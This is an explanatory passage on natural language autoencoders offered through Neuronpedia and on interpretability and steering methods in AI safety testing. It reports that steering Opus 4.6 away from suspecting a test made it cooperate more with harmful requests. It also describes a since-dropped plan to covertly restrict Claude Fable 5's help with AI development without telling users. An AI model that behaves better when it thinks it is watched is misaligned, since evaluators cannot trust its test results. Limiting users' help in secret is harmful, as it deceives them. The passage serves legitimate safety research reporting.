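Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *Natural Language Autoencoders* that Neuronpedia offers Anthropic's autoencoders for two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Programs can make 120 requests an hour, each for explanations of up to 16 tokens, for a total of 1,920 tokens, or a few pages of text. Anthropic also released its training code. The reinforcement learning for the Gemma version took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors, so a university laboratory could afford to train such an autoencoder, but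 few individuals could.

AI labs use these methods to test models before release. In its safety report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic used sparse autoencoder features and models that answer questions about activations. It also used steering to see how the model would behave if it didn't suspect a test. The researchers subtracted the activations for an ordinary prompt from those for a prompt stating that the model was being tested. They then steered against the difference at every layer, weakly enough to keep the text coherent.

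Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the finding that steering the model this way made it cooperate modestly more with harmful instructions and with misuse, while results on other tests changed little. Anthropic's report suggests that the model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or that suspecting a test may be part of how it recognizes a harmful request, in which case steering removes a useful defence. This experiment would be hard to run with a prompt, since telling a model that it isn't in a test might make it more suspicious.

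Anthropic also planned to steer a model while customers were using it. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said in its safety report that it would limit the model's help with developing advanced AI without telling the user, using methods that included steering vectors and altered prompts. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic dropped the hidden version within 48 hours, after a strong public reaction. The revised report describes a safeguard that switches such requests to an Opus model and lets users see when this happens.
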